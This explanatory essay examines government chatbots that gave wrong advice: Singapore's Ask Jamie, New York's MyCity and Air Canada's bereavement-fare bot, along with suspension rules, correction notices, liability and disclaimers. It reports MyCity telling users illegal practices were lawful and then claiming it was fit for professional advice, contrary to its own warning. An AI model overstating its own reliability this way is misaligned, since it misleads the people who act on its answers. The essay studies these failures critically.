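In October 2021, someone told Ask Jamie, the chatbot of Singapore's Ministry of Health, that their daughter had tested positive for COVID-19 and asked what to do. The chatbot recommended condoms or abstinence. When asked where to get a rapid test, it explained where to get a polio vaccine (Malay Mail, 2021). Both replies look like stored advice on other subjects, so the software had probably matched the questions to the wrong answers.

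After screenshots spread online, the ministry disabled the chatbot on 4 October for a "thorough system check" and referred people to the government's COVID-19 website. Other agencies' versions of Ask Jamie, which was in use on about 70 government sites, kept running. Leaving them running was reasonable if the fault lay in the ministry's own answers, but less so if it lay in the shared software. The errors were absurd enough for anyone to spot, but people might not have noticed if the chatbot had instead given last month's isolation period.

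An operator can write its rules for suspension before it needs them:

| What the operator knows | What it suspends | What users get instead |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers on one topic, with a known cause | That topic | The official sentence from the record, word for word |
| Wrong answers on unrelated topics, or no known cause | The whole service | A search of official pages, and the helpline number |
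| A possible intruder in the record or the instructions | The whole service, including stored answers | A notice on the authority's main website |

A duty officer should be able to do any of these within minutes, without waiting for the company that built the assistant. Suspending the assistant too readily will send people to a helpline that may already be overloaded, which is a good reason to make suspension by topic possible. Before restarting, the operator should find the cause and run fresh tests on the affected topic.

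### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City opened its chatbot for business owners in October 2023. In *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use*, the New York City Mayor's Office promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages". At a panel in March 2024, Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small business, brought up an Air Canada chatbot that had misled a customer and said, "That can't happen to government."

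The Markup published its investigation on 29 March. The chatbot had told users that businesses could refuse cash and take a cut of workers' tips, and that funeral homes could conceal their prices. It had also said that landlords could lock out tenants and turn away people with housing vouchers. With a few exceptions, all of this is illegal in New York. The Markup found similar errors when it asked in other languages.

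On 2 April Mayor Eric Adams said the chatbot would stay online while his staff fixed it. "Anyone that knows technology knows this is how it's done," he told reporters (Offenhartz, 2024, *New York City's AI chatbot*). The next day the chatbot wrongly claimed that an employer could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment. It also said a restaurant could serve cheese that a rat had bitten if the restaurant told customers.

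Adams was right that public use reveals errors testers miss, and the British government ran its pilots partly for that reason. But this only justifies tolerating errors nobody has found yet. The city already knew that its assistant's answers on housing and employment could lead people to break the law, and it could have blocked those topics the same day.

New York City kept its malfunctioning chatbot online but changed the warning on the page. The old warning said that the chatbot might "occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content". The new one called it a beta product and told users to double-check its answers and not to treat them as legal or professional advice. When a reporter asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it answered yes (The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active*).

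The city later improved some answers and apparently narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would take. But in March 2025 the city expanded the chatbot's scope from business to city services in general. In December, the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that the chatbot was still in beta testing and did not consistently give accurate answers.

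New York City shut down its chatbot to save money. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, faced a $12 billion budget gap and named the chatbot as a possible saving. He called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at about half a million dollars. By 4 February, 22 months after the investigation, the city had taken it down, leaving a message that the "beta test has ended" and a link to the city's main website (The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026)). The message did not correct the chatbot's earlier errors, such as its advice that shopkeepers could refuse cash.

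Nobody knows how many people acted on the wrong answers. The city had said it would delete most conversation data within 30 days. That protects privacy, but it also means the city could not have traced most of the people affected.

### Publishing a correction

A correction should tell people what was wrong, for how long, and what to do now. Suppose that on 9 March the assistant kept using the old isolation advice until its copy of the record refreshed at midnight. The operator could publish this notice:

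"Correction, 10 March. Between 09:00 and midnight on 9 March, this service told people who were ill to isolate for 5 days. The correct period was 10 days. We gave the wrong answer 160 times. If you received it, please isolate for 10 days, counted from the day you fell ill. We had not updated our copy of the guidance. We now update it within a minute of each change."

The operator needs a log of when each answer was given, its topic and the guidance entry itused. The log does not need to identify anyone, so the operator can keep it for much longer than 30 days. The notices that phones display when stored advice changes can also reach people who received a wrong answer. But a model can invent advice that matches no entry in the record, so the app should also store an identifier for each answer. The operator can then recall one bad answer without knowing who read it.

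The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that recommends better procedures to agencies, advises them in *Automated Legal Guidance at Federal Agencies* (2022) to correct errors promptly, give the date of the last update, and keep a searchable public archive that explains each update. Reporters will keep lists of an agency's mistakes even if the agency would rather not publish its own. People can also become suspicious when they discover a correction for themselves, as they did after WHO edited its description of a pandemic without announcing the change.

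### Who is liable for wrong advice

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's advice is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares on the day his grandmother died in November 2022. The chatbot replied that he could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if he had already travelled, but it linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, and the airline refused a refund.

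Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. Moffatt had to show five things:

- the airline owed him a duty of care;
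- its statement was untrue or misleading;
- it had made the statement negligently;
- he had reasonably relied on it;
- he had lost money as a result.

He succeeded on all five. The tribunal awarded him 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

The ruling carries limited weight. The law academic Steve Hedley called it "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis (Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*), and Business Law Today notes that the ruling did not come from a court. Air Canada also argued its case poorly. It claimed that its contract terms protected it but did not produce them.

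The tribunal's reasoning may not extend to governments. It based the duty of care on the commercial relationship between a company and its customer, and someone who asks a health agency how long to isolate is not buying anything. According to ACUS, American federal agencies generally hold that people cannot rely on automated legal guidance. Someone who breaks a rule by following an official assistant's advice may therefore still face the penalty.

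Agencies have a practical reason for this position. If every wrong answer were binding, a software fault could change a law passed by the legislature, and everyone else would bear the consequences. That argument is strong when someone claims a benefit the law does not allow, but much weaker when the state wants to punish someone for following its instructions. If a woman leaves isolation on the sixth day because the health agency's assistant said she could, she should not be fined, and waiving the fine would cost the government very little.

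ACUS asks each agency to decide whether relying on automated guidance in good faith should be a defence against a penalty, and to announce its decision prominently. It also recommends giving users a written record of the conversation, with the date and time. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, but someone who had asked by voice, or whose phone had run out of power in a flood, might have had no evidence. The recommendations are not binding, and ACUS adopted them before most agencies had an assistant based on a large language model.

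New York City has gone further, but only on paper. In 2025 its council passed the GUARD Act, a group of laws that require an independent Office of Algorithmic Accountability to assess the risks of the automated tools city agencies use, set binding standards for privacy, fairness and transparency, and run a process for public complaints and corrective action. Users of MyCity could have complained to such an office instead of a newspaper. The office was due to be set up by June 2026, and the city had budgeted $1.4 million for six staff, but in July there was still no sign of it, according to City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026).

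Within government, the responsible authority should answer for what is in the guidance record, and the operator should answer for any difference between the record and what the assistant told people. Either can recover costs from a supplier under its contract, but a member of the public should have to deal with only one office. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, warned New York that if a chatbot replaces a person, "you lose accountability while not getting anything in return". Naming an official who must respond to complaints would restore some accountability.

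### Whether a disclaimer is enough

New York defended its chatbot partly by pointing to the warnings on the page. A city spokesperson told Engadget (2024) that the warnings disclosed the risks, encouraged users to check answers against the links, and advised them not to treat the answers as professional advice. The city had a reasonable argument. Every assistant makes mistakes, people deserve to know that, and an adult who has read a clear warning can decide how much to rely on the answer. The Government Digital Service found that users expect such warnings and appreciate being able to check an answer at its source.

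This argument can fail in practice, as it did with New York City's MyCity chatbot. The chatbot often gave no links, so users had no sources to check. The page that carried the warning also described the chatbot as a source of "official NYC Business information", and the chatbot's own answers contradicted the warning. The eight symptom checkers of March 2020 also carried some kind of disclaimer, but the disclaimers did not make their advice current.

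A general warning can also lead people to ignore more good answers than bad ones. If an assistant is right 95% of the time and the warning makes people ignore some of its answers at random, they will ignore 19 good answers for every bad one. If they check every answer instead, the assistant saves them little time. The tribunal in *Moffatt* saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another.

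The tribunal did not rule on a disclaimer, however, so the case does not show that a prominent one would fail in law. A government might well avoid liability with the right wording, but the person who followed the advice would then bear the loss, and in an emergency that person often has no time to check. Someone who reads at 15:45 that there is no evacuation order for Mill Street cannot be expected to phone the sheriff before believing it.

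Operators should keep warnings about specific gaps, such as missing evacuation orders. They should not launch an assistant on any topic where the only protection against a known error is a disclaimer asking people not to rely on it.
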